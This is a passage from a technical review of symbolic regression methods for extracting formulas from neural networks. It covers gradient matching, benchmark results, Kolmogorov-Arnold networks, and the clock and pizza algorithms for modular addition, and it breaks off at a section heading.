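The selection rule may also have made overfitting more likely. Suppose that the best one-node formula has a loss of 10,000, x₀ + x₁ has a loss of 100, and the next formula on the front, of size 17, has a loss of 50. The sum scores log(100)/2 = 2.3, far more than the long formula's log(2)/14 = 0.05. But PySR's default setting excludes every formula with a loss above 75, including the sum. When a model is nearly always right, all of the correct formula's remaining error comes from the model's mistakes. If any longer formula removes more than a third of that error, PySR will exclude the correct one. Tan and colleagues do not publish the losses for this front, so it is unclear whether this happened.

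Comparing the selected formula with x₀ + x₁ on new pairs of numbers could help distinguish a real bias from overfitting, because overfitted terms should lose their advantage. Repeating the search on different samples could also help, because a real bias should produce similar terms each time. A third test is to check the model's errors against the formula's predictions. For example, the term containing 1/(x₀ − 70.16) adds about 33 to the answer for 100 + 999, but only 1 to the answer for 999 + 999. Tan and colleagues report none of these tests, so the extra terms are weak evidence of systematic errors.

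For counting, the front did not include the correct formula, and the selected one uses only the first four of the six digits. Tan and colleagues suggest this may be linked to proofs that transformers with limited numerical precision cannot count exactly in strings of arbitrary length, but those proofs don't rule out counting to six. There are only 64 possible strings, so a full table of the model's answers would show whether it ignores the last two digits, without a formula search.

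### Local formulas

If a component is too complicated for one short formula, researchers can still search for a formula that holds near a single input. SymTorch includes a method for this called SLIME, which Fong and Motani introduced in 2025. It collects the nearest real data points, adds random points around the chosen input and searches for a formula that fits the network's outputs there. Tan and colleagues compared SLIME with LIME, a popular method that fits a linear formula, at five inputs from each of two data sets, on house prices and concrete strength. SLIME had the lower error at all ten inputs, but at four of them its R² against the network was negative, which means that a constant equal to the average output would have done better.

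### Why matching outputs fails for classifiers

Some components compute a simple quantity but output a distorted version of it, and a search on their outputs then has to describe the distortion as well. Wetzel argues that this is the normal situation in classifiers. The final step in a network that sorts inputs into two classes is usually the sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the network bases its decision on a quantity g, its output is

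F(x) = sigmoid(φ(g(x))),

where φ is some function that training happened to produce.

In Wetzel's ellipse example, g is x₁² + 2x₂², and the network must output nearly 0 inside the ellipse and nearly 1 outside. Training can achieve this with any φ that is strongly negative for g below 1 and strongly positive for g above 1. φ might be 50(g − 1) or a curve with no short formula. The outputs depend on φ as much as on g, so a search could fail even though the network's decision depends on a simple formula. The same problem affects hidden neurons, because later layers can undo whatever φ does. In the graph networks the message was at least a linear mixture of forces, but here the distortion can be any invertible function.

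An earlier paper, *Exploring Hidden Semantics in Neural Networks with Symbolic Regression* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2022), dealt with part of the problem. A classifier's outputs on its training data give little information about where one class ends and the next begins, so Luo and colleagues drew random points and kept those where the network was closest to undecided between the classes. They fitted all the layers at once, approximating each layer's output as w·f(h) + b, where f is the layer's formula, w and b are lists of constants, and h is the output of the previous layer's formula. Choosing points this way gives the search more informative data, but the search still has to reproduce the outputs, including φ.

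### Matching gradients

Wetzel's solution is to compare directions instead of values. The gradient of a function, written ∇f, is the list of its derivatives with respect to each input, and it points in the direction in which the function rises fastest. Remove the final sigmoid from the network and call the rest f, so that f(x) = φ(g(x)). By the chain rule,

∇f(x) = φ′(g(x))·∇g(x).

At any given point, φ′(g(x)) is a single number. If φ is increasing, this number is positive, so it changes the length of the gradient but not its direction. Dividing each gradient by its length, written |∇f|, removes φ altogether:

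∇f/|∇f| = ∇g/|∇g|.

(If φ is decreasing, the two directions are opposite and the search finds −g, which is just as useful.)

Suppose the network computes f = g³, where g = x² + y². At the point (3, 4), the gradient of g is (2x, 2y) = (6, 8), which has length 10 and normalizes to (0.6, 0.8). The gradient of f is 3g² = 1,875 times the gradient of g, or (11250, 15000), which has length 18,750 and also normalizes to (0.6, 0.8). The wrong candidate x² + 2y² has the gradient (6, 16), which normalizes to (0.35, 0.94).

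The search minimizes the average squared distance between the formula's normalized gradients and the network's. At a single point, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two gradients. At (3, 4), it is 0 for the formula x² + y² and 0.08 for x² + 2y².

Matching gradients everywhere also guarantee that f is a function of g, provided that all the points with the same value of g are connected. Along a curve where g is constant, the gradient of g is at right angles to the curve, so the gradient of f is too, and f is also constant. Wetzel's proof requires only that the region of inputs is closed, bounded and without holes, which is not quite enough. For x between −1 and 1, let g = x², and let f be x² for positive x and 2x² for negative x. The normalized gradients agree everywhere, but g is 1 at both ends while f is 2 at one and 1 at the other. When the points with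 the same value of g form separate pieces, a perfect match shows only that f is constant on each piece.

Wetzel tested the method on six artificial classification rules with 10,000 points each. The networks used ELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, because the sudden change in ReLU's slope disturbs the gradients. Wetzel also discarded points that the network classified with more than 99.99% confidence, because the sigmoid is almost flat there and provides little gradient for training. For comparison, Wetzel ran an ordinary formula search to classify the same data without a network.

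| True rule | Closest formula from gradients | Search without a network |
|---|---|---|
| x₁² + 2x₂² > 1 | correct | correct |
| x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + 2x₂² > 5 | linear; its square, rescaled, is x₁² + 2.81x₁x₂ + 1.97x₂² | failed |
| x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) > 1 | correct | correct |
| exp(x₁ − x₂) − πx₃ > 1 | correct, with 3.125 for π | correct |
| x₁·exp(−½(x₂² + x₃²)) > 1/5 | correct, with 0.479 for ½ | failed |
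| x₁x₂/((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²) > 1 | x₁x₂ − ((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²) | failed |

Wetzel treats the last result as an approximation because the search replaced a division with a subtraction, but it may describe the network exactly. A ratio of positive numbers is greater than 1 exactly when the numerator minus the denominator is greater than 0, so the two rules put every point in the same class. The training labels gave only the classes, so the network could have learned either rule.

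The result for the second rule is less convincing than its coefficients suggest. The formula found is the square of one linear expression, while the true rule, (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ + 2x₂), is the product of two different ones. As a result, the formula's boundary is made of straight lines instead of the true rule's curve.

The main weakness of the comparison is that Wetzel chose each formula from the front by its closeness to the known answer. The error usually dropped most steeply at that formula, so a criterion like PySR's score would often have found it. But for the fifth rule, the error barely dropped at the correct formula, and someone who did not know the answer would have had little reason to choose it.

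Gradient matching also cannot find the threshold (5 in the second rule), because adding a constant to a formula does not change its gradient. The threshold has to be fitted afterwards. The method does not work for functions of a single variable, because all increasing functions of one variable have the same normalized gradient. It also cannot recover a quantity that the network has spread over several neurons.

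For networks that predict numbers, Wetzel suggests using gradients to split the search for a formula into two steps. For example, the function a/(exp(bx₁ + c·sin(dx₂)) + 1) depends on its inputs only through z = x₁ + (c/b)·sin(dx₂). Gradient matching can find z, and an ordinary one-variable search can then find the formula for the output in terms of z.

### Finding quantities without labels

Patel and Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, used the method on networks trained without values of the quantity to be recovered. They trained Siamese networks, in which one network processes several inputs and training compares its outputs. For a moving particle, each training example consists of three measurements of position and velocity, two from the same trajectory and one from another. Training pulls the outputs for the matching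 pair together and pushes the third away. To do this with its single output, the network must compute a number that stays the same along a trajectory but differs between trajectories, such as the particle's energy. Any invertible function of the energy would work equally well, so the output again involves an unknown φ.

In all twelve experiments, the front contained a formula equivalent to the known one or very close to it. For a particle with energy v²/2 + x²/2 + x⁴/4, where v is its velocity, the search found v² + x² + 0.513x⁴, almost exactly twice the energy. In other experiments, the search recovered angular momentum, the spacetime interval of special relativity, and the trace and determinant of a matrix, which do not change when the matrix is written in different coordinates.

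Knowing the answers helped here too, because Patel and Wetzel picked the formula on each front that was closest to the correct one. For the particle just described, the search also found a formula with exp(x²), which is close to 1 + x² + x⁴/2 when x is small. Someone looking for an unknown law could have chosen that formula instead. In some experiments, the network had learned only a polynomial approximation of the true quantity, and they corrected this by sampling a wider range of inputs.

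Patel and Wetzel's method for finding several quantities in the same data does not require knowing the answer. Their networks first learned the trace of a matrix. Patel and Wetzel then built training examples in which all three matrices had the same trace. The trace no longer helped, so the network learned the determinant.

### How often a search recovers a known formula

Researchers usually measure the reliability of search programs by generating data from known formulas and counting how many the programs recover. The standard collection of test problems is SRBench, published in 2021. According to *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025), it contains 130 problems with a known formula and 122 without. Most of the known formulas come from Richard Feynman's physics lectures.

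Gao and colleagues compare their program, MorphingNet, with published SRBench results at different levels of random noise. The table shows the percentage of the 130 problems on which each program reached an R² above 0.999. At a noise level of 0.1, the noise is about a tenth as large as the typical value being predicted.

| Program | No noise | Noise 0.01 | Noise 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MorphingNet | 97 | 96 | 70 |
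| MRGP | 88 | 83 | 3 |
| Operon | 85 | 85 | 68 |
| AI Feynman | 74 | 69 | 12 |
| GP-GOMEA | 71 | 72 | 67 |

A little noise has almost no effect, but at the highest noise level two of the programs fail on nearly every problem. MRGP ranks second on clean data but last on the noisiest, so a program's rank on clean data does not predict how well it handles noise.

These figures measure accuracy, and a program can reach an R² above 0.999 with the wrong formula. Recovering the exact formula is harder. PySR recovered about 30% of the formulas in *ERBench* (2026), a newer benchmark that counts only exact matches, and the other programs recovered almost none. PySR was nearly perfect on formulas with one to three operators, but its success rate fell as formulas got longer or the data got noisier. *EditSR* (2026) reports that noise also reduced exact recovery on SRBench's physics formulas. The rate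 fell more than average for several programs that had done extremely well on clean data, including Operon and AI Feynman.

By this measure the force laws are hard problems. The size-18 formula in the earlier table has nine operators, well beyond the range in which PySR is nearly perfect. The search had the help of clean network outputs and seven variables, including the distance r, that people had chosen in advance.

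Every extra candidate variable makes a search harder. If a formula has places for five variables, there are 7⁵, or about 17,000, ways to fill them from seven candidates. With the 32 variables that Tan and colleagues kept for each language-model layer, there are 32⁵, or about 34 million, ways.

MorphingNet can recover exact formulas even when many variables are irrelevant. It trains a network whose parts are adjustable formulas, rather than assembling formulas from a library, and then rewrites the result in familiar functions. Gao and colleagues tested it on noise-free artificial data with up to 50 inputs, only a few of which mattered. It returned the exact formula in 96 of 104 cases. One formula started with 519 constants and ended as 0.796·exp(z₂)·sin(z₁), where z₁ and z₂ combine a few of the 50 inputs. In 34 further cases, the true formula used two functions missing from the list used for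 rewriting, and MorphingNet recovered none of these formulas exactly.

SRBench avoids this difficulty because its formulas are known, so it can give every program the operators they need. Nobody can do this for an unfamiliar network. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) reviews other criticisms, including that SRBench draws its physics inputs evenly from fixed ranges, unlike real measurements, and that overall averages hide important differences between programs. In *Call for Action* (2025), Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues tested nearly twice as many programs on an updated version of SRBench and found that none was best on all data sets.

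Distillation also differs from these benchmarks in the kind of error involved. Random noise averages out over enough measurements, but a network's errors do not, because the network makes the same error every time it receives the same input. Collecting more outputs gives the search more detail about the errors as well as the law, and a long enough formula will fit both.

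## Reading formulas from networks built of one-variable functions

Each extra variable makes a formula search harder, so functions with a single input are the easiest to identify. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) consists of such functions and addition. Anyone can plot each function as a curve and try to recognise it, which has made KANs popular with people who want to turn a whole network into a formula.

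### A curve on every connection

Write φ_(j,i) for the function on the connection from input i to node j. The output of the node is the sum

y_j = Σ_i φ_(j,i)(x_i).

A KAN with two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output has the shape [2,5,1] and contains 2×5 + 5×1 = 15 functions. Each function is usually a spline, a curve made of short polynomial pieces that join smoothly, and training adjusts its coefficients.

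KANs are named after a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s. It states that any continuous function of n variables on a bounded region can be written using only one-variable functions and addition, with two layers and 2n + 1 hidden nodes. These one-variable functions can be jagged or even fractal, so the resulting formula may not be readable. The developers of KANs therefore allowed any number of layers and nodes, hoping that most functions in science could then be written with smooth one-variable functions.

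A curve can be informative even if nobody can name it. *KAN* describes a network trained on exp(J₀(20x) + y²), where J₀ is a Bessel function, a wave whose height shrinks with distance. The KAN learned the wave without a library of functions, and a person could see it in the plot.

### Converting a KAN by hand

The developers' main example is the function exp(sin(πx) + y²). A hypothetical user has a table of its inputs and outputs but not the formula, and starts with a [2,5,1] network.

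The user first trains the network with a penalty that makes it rely on few connections. Write |φ| for the average absolute output of a connection over the training data. The quantity that training minimises is

prediction error + λ·(sum of all |φ| + sum of the layers' entropies),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The entropy of a layer is −Σ p·log p, where p is each connection's share of the layer's total |φ|. Two connections with equal shares have an entropy of 0.69, and two with shares of 99% and 1% have an entropy of 0.06. The first part of the penalty shrinks every function, and the entropy concentrates what remains in a few of them. The developers found that shrinking alone did not remove enough connections.

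A pruning program then keeps only the hidden nodes whose strongest incoming and strongest outgoing connections both have |φ| above 0.01. This removes four of the five hidden nodes and leaves a [2,1,1] network with three curves: one from x to the hidden node, one from y to the hidden node, and one from the hidden node to the output.

The user looks at these curves and recognises a sine, a parabola and an exponential. They need not match the textbook functions exactly, because training can stretch and shift them. For example, the hidden node could compute h = 0.5·sin(πx) + 0.5y² + 0.1 and the last connection exp(2h − 0.2), which gives the right output. The program therefore fits

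y ≈ c·f(ax + b) + d

to each curve, where f is the function that the user chose, and x and y now stand for the curve's own input and output. It tries a grid of values for a and b, and finds c and d by linear regression.

Once pruning has found the right shape for this small network, the learned curves can differ from the true ones only by stretching and shifting, apart from training errors. Suppose that F(φ₁(x) + φ₂(y)) equals exp(sin(πx) + y²) everywhere and that F has an inverse. Then φ₁(x) + φ₂(y) must equal a(sin(πx) + y²) + b for some constants a and b, for much the same reason that the messages in the graph network had to be linear mixtures of forces.

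Finally, the user trains the constants a, b, c and d with the three chosen functions fixed. The error drops to machine precision, the limit of the computer's arithmetic, which indicates that all three choices were right. A computer algebra program then combines the functions and constants into 1.0·e^(1.0y² + 1.0·sin(3.14x)).

This last step makes the formula accurate, but it also makes it a less exact description of the network. The splines only approximated the three functions, so a formula that matches the data to machine precision must differ slightly from the network.

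### Where a person has to step in

If the curves are hard to recognise, the software can suggest functions, but a person may still have to experiment. *KAN 2.0* (2024), the sequel to the original paper, describes a network that learned the relativistic mass m₀/√(1 − v²/c²). Besides m₀, v and c, the network received two quantities that physicists often use, β = v/c and γ = 1/√(1 − β²). The formula equals m₀γ, and with one random starting point the network used only γ of these two. With another it used both, which is possible because γ is close to 1 + β²/2 at low speeds. The researchers removed the connection from γ, retrained and got an error of 0.00065. Removing the connection from β instead gave an error of 0.000002, so they kept γ.

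In another case, a KAN had learned the kinetic energy of a relativistic particle, 1/√(1 − v²) − 1 in suitable units, as a single curve. The software's suggestions failed because the formula applies one function to the result of another, and no function in the library matched it. The researchers guessed that the first function was a square and trained a small new KAN with that function fixed. With u = v², the remaining function was 1/√(1 − u) − 1, which is 1/√x scaled and shifted.

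Smaller networks are not always easier to read. Einstein's rule for adding velocities, in units where the speed of light is 1, is (u + v)/(1 + uv). The developers of KANs worked out by hand that a network would need five layers for it, since it contains a product and a division. Pruning found a network with two. They explained this with a trick from relativity:

(u + v)/(1 + uv) = tanh(artanh u + artanh v),

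where artanh is the inverse of the hyperbolic tangent, tanh. For u = v = 0.5, both sides are 0.8. A physicist who did not know the trick might discover it from such a network. However, the right side needs only one hidden node, and the pruned network had two, so it may have been computing the result in yet another way.

Products cause much of this difficulty. The original KANs had to build them out of squares, and *KAN 2.0* notes that it is far from obvious at first sight what such a network is doing. The paper therefore introduces nodes that multiply. A network with these nodes, trained on xy, used one of them, and all its curves were straight lines.

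### Fitting every curve automatically

A network with hundreds of connections has too many curves to inspect by eye. The usual automatic method fits every function in a library to each curve, adjusting a, b, c and d separately for each function, and keeps the best fit. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues, 2026) calls this method AutoSym.

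Many versions also penalise complicated functions. In *KAN-SR*, Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez (2025) multiply each function's squared error by 5^Θ, where Θ is a complexity rating. A function rated one point higher than another must have less than a fifth of its squared error to be chosen. They chose the ratings arbitrarily and tuned them during their experiments. They also try to split the problem into simpler parts before fitting any curves, because they found no single KAN shape that suits every target.

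In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Thermoelectric Materials Design with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Fronzi, Stampfl and colleagues (2025) used automatic fitting on a network of shape [128,16,1], which has 2,064 curves before pruning. They accepted a function if its R² was at least 0.9, which allows a typical error of up to about a third of the curve's standard deviation. The 128 inputs are outputs of another network, which encodes crystal structures as lists of numbers. Even a perfect formula for one of these curves would mean little to a physicist until someone worked out what its input represents.

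Sovrano and colleagues describe two weaknesses of fitting each curve separately. The first is that very different functions can fit the same curve almost equally well over a limited range. Suppose that a curve is exactly x² for x between −1 and 1. The function

200·(1 − cos(0.1x))

never differs from it by more than 0.001 in that range, and its R² is above 0.999999. Yet at x = 20 it gives 283 instead of 400, and at x = 63 it has fallen back almost to zero. A spline is never exactly a square, so tiny training errors can decide whether the program reports a square or a cosine. A penalty for complexity can settle the matter, but then the result depends on ratings that somebody made up.

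The second weakness is that the program evaluates the fit of each curve separately, although later functions can enlarge its errors. In exp(sin(πx) + y²), with x and y between −1 and 1, the sum in the brackets ranges from −1 to 2. Suppose the fitted curves make this sum too large by 0.05. The output is then too large by 0.02 where the sum should be −1, and by 0.38 where it should be 2. A separate fit gives the error in the sum the same weight in both places. Any error in an early layer also changes the inputs to later curves, which the program fitted as if those inputs were correct.

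Training may also produce curves that have no short formula. Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, trained a KAN with a multiplication node on sin(x)/x. The network predicted accurately, but no short expression matched any of its curves. It can multiply sin(x) by 1/x, but it can also multiply sin(x)·g(x) by 1/(x·g(x)) for any function g that is never zero, much as the graph network could move a particle's mass from one part to another. Most choices of g have no short formula.

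Conversion can therefore reduce accuracy considerably. Gao and colleagues found that the median normalised error of KANs on eight noise-free problems rose from 0.0049 with splines to 0.015 after conversion to formulas.

### Trying each function inside the network

Sovrano and colleagues propose choosing each function by its effect on the whole network. Their main method, greedy in-context symbolic regression, works as follows:

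1. Rank the connections that still have splines by importance, and take the highest.
2. Replace its spline with one function from the library, train the whole network for 100 steps, and record its error on data set aside for the purpose.
3. Restore the network and repeat step 2 with every other function in the library.
4. Keep the function that gave the lowest error, and return to step 1.

The library has 25 functions, including powers, roots, exponentials, logarithms, trigonometric functions and a bell curve. Converting one connection therefore takes 2,500 training steps, and converting twenty takes 50,000. Training the original network took only about 1,000 steps at the standard settings.

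They also tried gated matching pursuit, which needs less computation. Every connection starts as a weighted mixture of all 25 functions. As training adjusts the weights, the program gradually discards the weakest functions until five are left, and the greedy method then chooses among those five. On two of the ten test problems, this method produced no usable network at the standard settings, perhaps because it discarded functions before their weights had settled.

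Sovrano and colleagues tested AutoSym and the greedy method on ten physics formulas from the Feynman collection in SRBench. They used both ordinary KANs and FastKANs, which build their curves from bell-shaped bumps instead of splines. For each formula, they started from a standard configuration and changed one setting at a time: the number of addition nodes in the hidden layer (5 to 100), the strength of the penalty (0.0001 to 0.1), the number of pruning rounds (1, 3 or 5) and the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the split of the data. The table shows the median squared error on test data for five of the ten formulas, across all settings except the seed.

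| Problem | AutoSym | FastKAN, AutoSym | Greedy | FastKAN, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I.12.1 | 9.49 | 1.03 | 0.0331 | 0.0212 |
| I.13.4 | 69.4 | 9.59 | 0.643 | 1.02 |
| II.34.29a | 0.000217 | 0.0000305 | 0.000672 | 0.000487 |
| II.6.15a | 0.00258 | 0.00223 | 0.00237 | 0.00239 |
| II.6.15b | 0.000222 | 0.0000670 | 0.000216 | 0.000168 |

The largest improvement was on I.12.1, the friction formula, which is a product of two variables. The median error fell 99.8%, from 9.49 to 0.0212. Both the type of curve and the selection method changed, but most of the gain came from the selection method, since the greedy method alone reduced the error to 0.0331.

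AutoSym's results also varied widely with the random seed. On I.13.4, a formula for kinetic energy, its error over three seeds averaged 1,310 with a standard deviation of 2,210. Because errors cannot be negative, these figures imply that one run had an error of about 3,900 and the other two had errors below 100. The greedy method's error averaged 0.735 with a standard deviation of 0.394.

A greedy method had the lowest median error on seven of the ten problems. On the other three, listed last in the table, fitting each curve of a FastKAN separately did best. The differences on II.6.15a are too small to be meaningful, but on II.34.29a the separate fits had about one-sixteenth the error of the greedy method on the same type of network. Sovrano and colleagues suggest that FastKAN's bumps sometimes produce curves that are easier to identify.

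The comparison with AutoSym is somewhat uneven. AutoSym was run without its complexity penalty, on the grounds that arbitrary ratings would decide the near-ties, so the results do not show how well versions with a penalty would do. The greedy method also gets many times more training, and the study does not separate the benefit of extra training from that of choosing functions in place.

Two other limits matter more to someone who wants to explain a network. The errors measure the formulas' accuracy on the data, and Sovrano and colleagues do not report how closely the formulas' outputs match those of the original networks.

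The other limit is that the greedy method changes the network while converting it. Each trial trains all the connections, including those that still have splines. By the time the program reaches the tenth connection, that connection's curve may differ greatly from the one the original training produced. The final formula then describes a different network from the original. This does not matter to a scientist looking for a law in the data, but it is a serious problem for an engineer who wants to know how an existing network works. The engineer could at least save a copy of the original network and compare its outputs with the formula's.

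A stable error does not guarantee a stable formula either. Sovrano and colleagues inspected the formulas and found them more consistent than AutoSym's, but they did not measure how closely the formulas agreed, partly because the same function can be written in many ways.

### Networks that become formulas during training

If curves learned freely are hard to name, an alternative is to make training produce nameable ones. Bagrow and Bongard do this with softly symbolified KANs (S2KANs). Each connection starts as a sum of many terms: familiar functions such as sin x and 1/x, polynomials, waves of different frequencies, and an ordinary spline. Every term has a gate, a number that multiplies it and that training can push to exactly zero. The quantity to minimise is

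½·log(prediction error) + β·k·log(n)/(2n),

where n is the number of training examples, k is roughly the number of constants still in use, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A familiar function adds 1 to k, while a spline adds 15 in most of their experiments. The network therefore keeps a spline only where it improves the predictions enough to pay for its constants.

Bagrow and Bongard also propose symbolic fidelity, a measure of how readable the curves are. It is the share of connections with a noticeable effect whose curves a short expression can match. In the strictest version, the expression must be a single stretched and shifted function, with an error of at most 1% of the curve's standard deviation. The table gives medians over 30 networks of each kind.

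| Data set | R², KAN | R², S2KAN | Curves, KAN | Curves, S2KAN | Symbolic fidelity, KAN | Symbolic fidelity, S2KAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft wing noise | 0.911 | 0.912 | 30 | 26 | 10.5% | 22.4% |
| Concrete strength | 0.915 | 0.894 | 448 | 61 | 0% | 77.8% |
| Power plant output | 0.932 | 0.937 | 25 | 16 | 0% | 35.5% |
| Superconductors | 0.696 | 0.682 | 30 | 16 | 0% | 19.4% |

The S2KANs predicted about as well as the ordinary KANs and had far more readable curves, though on three of the four data sets most of their curves still failed the strict test. The difference in size is harder to judge, because the ordinary KANs were not pruned, which would have removed some of their connections. On artificial problems with known formulas, the S2KANs sometimes did worse. For sin(x²)·cos(x) − 1, ordinary KANs of two shapes with a hidden layer had an R² of 1.0000, while S2KANs of the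 same shapes had 0.95 and 0.80.

Bagrow and Bongard also point out that readable curves do not guarantee a readable formula. Written out in full, the concrete network would be a formula with dozens of functions, some nested inside others. The individual functions can also be misleading. In one network, the largest contribution to the predicted hardening of concrete between day 3 and day 365 combines a linear function of the logarithm of age with two wave terms. The wave terms only bend the line into the right shape over the ages in the data, since concrete does not get stronger and weaker in cycles.

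*SMILE* (Montazerin, Ortega and Srivastava, 2026) uses no splines. Each hidden layer has five neurons, which compute a sine, a product, the identity function (which returns its input unchanged), a logarithm and an exponential. The product neuron uses its weights as exponents, so weights of 1 and −1 give x₁/x₂, and a weight of 0.5 gives a square root. After training, a program removes the least useful connections one by one while the fit stays good. It then refits the constants and rounds them to simple values such as integers, fractions or π wherever this barely changes the output.

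This design makes the method good at recovering exact formulas from noisy data. On the Feynman problems without noise, SMILE ranked third in exact recovery, behind PySR and another program, ParFam. Noise reduced its success rate by at most 8%, compared with more than 30% for the other two, and at the highest noise level SMILE ranked first. Montazerin and colleagues credit the pruning and rounding, which remove small terms that fit only the noise. The tradeoff is lower average accuracy, with fewer formulas reaching an R² above 0.999 than with the best programs. Deeper networks were more accurate but did not recover more exact formulas, because they were harder to prune.

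MorphingNet, the network of adjustable formulas from Gao and colleagues, has two types of unit. One of them, in its simplest form, computes

J(z) = (e^(qz) − 1)/q, with q = α + iω,

where i is the square root of −1. If ω is zero, this is an exponential curve. If α is zero, its real part is the wave sin(ωz)/ω. Between these cases it is a wave that grows or fades. Training can therefore turn an exponential into a wave by small changes to two constants, whereas a search program has to replace one function with another. The trained network is already a formula, so writing it down loses no accuracy.

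That formula is usually too long to read. In the tests on artificial data, the median formula had 23 operations and 107 constants before the program rewrote it using familiar functions, and 7 operations and 10 constants afterwards. The program accepts a substitution only if the error stays below a fixed limit. Here too, the short formula can use different steps from the network's. MorphingNet's other type of unit computes a ratio of polynomials, which can approximate a sine closely but never equal it. Replacing such a ratio with a sine may bring the formula closer to the true law, but it also adds a function that the network never computed.

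All three methods require training a new network on the data, so they cannot explain an existing one. Someone with an ordinary MLP could train a KAN or a MorphingNet to imitate its outputs, and might obtain a formula that closely matches those outputs. But the intermediate steps in the formula would come from the imitating network rather than the MLP.

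## Deriving a formula by hand from the weights

A formula that describes an existing network has to come from that network's weights. Researchers have derived such formulas most thoroughly for small networks that add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by a prime p, in four papers published in 2023 and 2024. The first paper gave a formula for the network's outputs, and the last derived how the neurons produce them.

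### Addition on a circle

The expression (a+b) mod p means the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 59, adding 40 and 30 gives 11, because 70 − 59 = 11. Since a and b each range from 0 to 58, there are 59² = 3,481 possible input pairs.

The network receives each number as a separate symbol, with no hint that 6 comes after 5. In the simplest version, neuron i has a table uᵢ with one number for each possible input, and a list of output weights Wᵢ with one number for each possible answer. The score of answer c, called its logit, is

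logit(c) = Σᵢ Wᵢ(c)·ReLU(uᵢ(a) + uᵢ(b)),

and the network gives the answer with the highest score. With 512 neurons and p = 59, the tables and lists hold 60,416 numbers.

The Fourier transform makes these numbers readable by rewriting a list as a sum of waves. Any list of 59 numbers equals a constant plus 29 cosine waves of the form r·cos(2πfx/59 + φ), with f running from 1 to 29. Here f is the frequency, the number of full cycles between x = 0 and x = 59, r is the wave's size, and φ is its phase, or how far it is shifted. These waves are the list's Fourier components. They suit the task because each has the same value at x and at x + 59, so taking the remainder after division by 59 doesn't change a wave's value. Adding b to x also changes only the wave's phase. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this is why a few shared waves can represent the whole addition table.

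With k = 2πf/p, a wave becomes cos(kx + φ). "Frequency 12" means f = 12, so k = 2π·12/59.

### The clock formula

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a small transformer with p = 113. It had 512 neurons, preceded by an attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input. After a Fourier transform of the weights, only five of the 56 possible frequencies mattered: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. They proposed that for each of these key frequencies the network places a and b on a circle, at the points (cos ka, sin ka) and (cos kb, sin kb), adds the two angles, and scores each answer by

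cos(k(a+b−c)).

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The final score is the sum over the key frequencies.

A single frequency would also give the right answer the highest score, but by a small margin. With p = 59 and frequency 12, an answer that is 5 too high scores 0.994, against 1 for the right answer, because 12 × 5 = 60 shifts the wave by only 1/59 of a cycle more than a full cycle. Adding other frequencies widens the margin. With frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22 weighted equally, the right answer scores 4, the answer that is 5 too high scores 0.85, and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is 19 away from the right one, scores 1.89.

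Three measurements supported the proposal. Ten combinations of neurons, one for the cosine and one for the sine of each of the five key frequencies, accounted for nearly all of the weights from the neurons to the scores. Nanda and colleagues computed those combinations for every input and found that multiples of cos(k(a+b)) and sin(k(a+b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variance in each combination. The clock formula, with one fitted constant per frequency, explained 95% of the variance in the 1.4 million scores.

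That established what comes out of the neurons, but not how they produce it. To get cos(k(a+b)) from the two points on the circle, the network needs products, because

cos(k(a+b)) = cos ka·cos kb − sin ka·sin kb,

and a ReLU neuron only adds and clips. Nanda and colleagues fitted quadratic polynomials in these sines and cosines to the neurons' activations. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a polynomial at a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance. But a fitted polynomial does not explain why clipping a sum should give a product.

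### The pizza formula

Attention can multiply, so it might have been supplying some of the products. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, took that possibility away by training networks with p = 59 whose attention was constant, whatever the input. Such a network can only add the two points on the circle before they reach the neurons. Write m for half the sum of the two angles, k(a+b)/2, and d for half their difference, k(a−b)/2. The midpoint between the two points is then

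½(cos ka + cos kb, sin ka + sin kb) = cos d·(cos m, sin m).

It lies inside the circle, at the angle m or directly opposite, so the neurons have to double the angle. Its distance from the centre, |cos(k(a−b)/2)|, has nothing to do with the answer but stays in the result as a factor:

|cos(k(a−b)/2)|·cos(k(a+b−c)).

Zhong and colleagues named this the pizza algorithm, because the midpoints fall into slices, and named the earlier one the clock algorithm. To compare the two formulas, they reduced a trained network to one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the resulting scores, and the clock formula explained 75%.

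The extra factor makes some frequencies nearly useless for some inputs. For a = 40, b = 8 and frequency 12, k(a−b)/2 = π·12·32/59 = 6.508π, and the absolute value of its cosine is 0.027. The two inputs are almost exactly opposite each other on this circle, so their midpoint is almost at the centre, where all the slices meet. The right answer, 48, scores 0.027 and no wrong answer can score below −0.027, so frequency 12 contributes almost nothing to the choice.

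The other frequencies still work, because the same two numbers are not opposite on every circle. The factors for frequencies 18, 21 and 22 are 0.73, 0.34 and 0.98. With equal weights, the right answer would still score highest, but it would lead the best wrong answer by 0.44, compared with 2.11 under the clock formula.

To explain how the neurons double the angle, Zhong and colleagues pointed out that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and that a ReLU layer can easily compute absolute values. In a related network with two hidden layers, they wrote out all 44 neurons that served one circle, with their coefficients, and plotted one of the weighted sums, which closely followed 8·cos(2t + 2). The plot confirmed that the angle doubles, but the expression with 44 fitted terms only restates the network's computation and doesn't explain why the terms add up to a cosine.

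### A solution on paper

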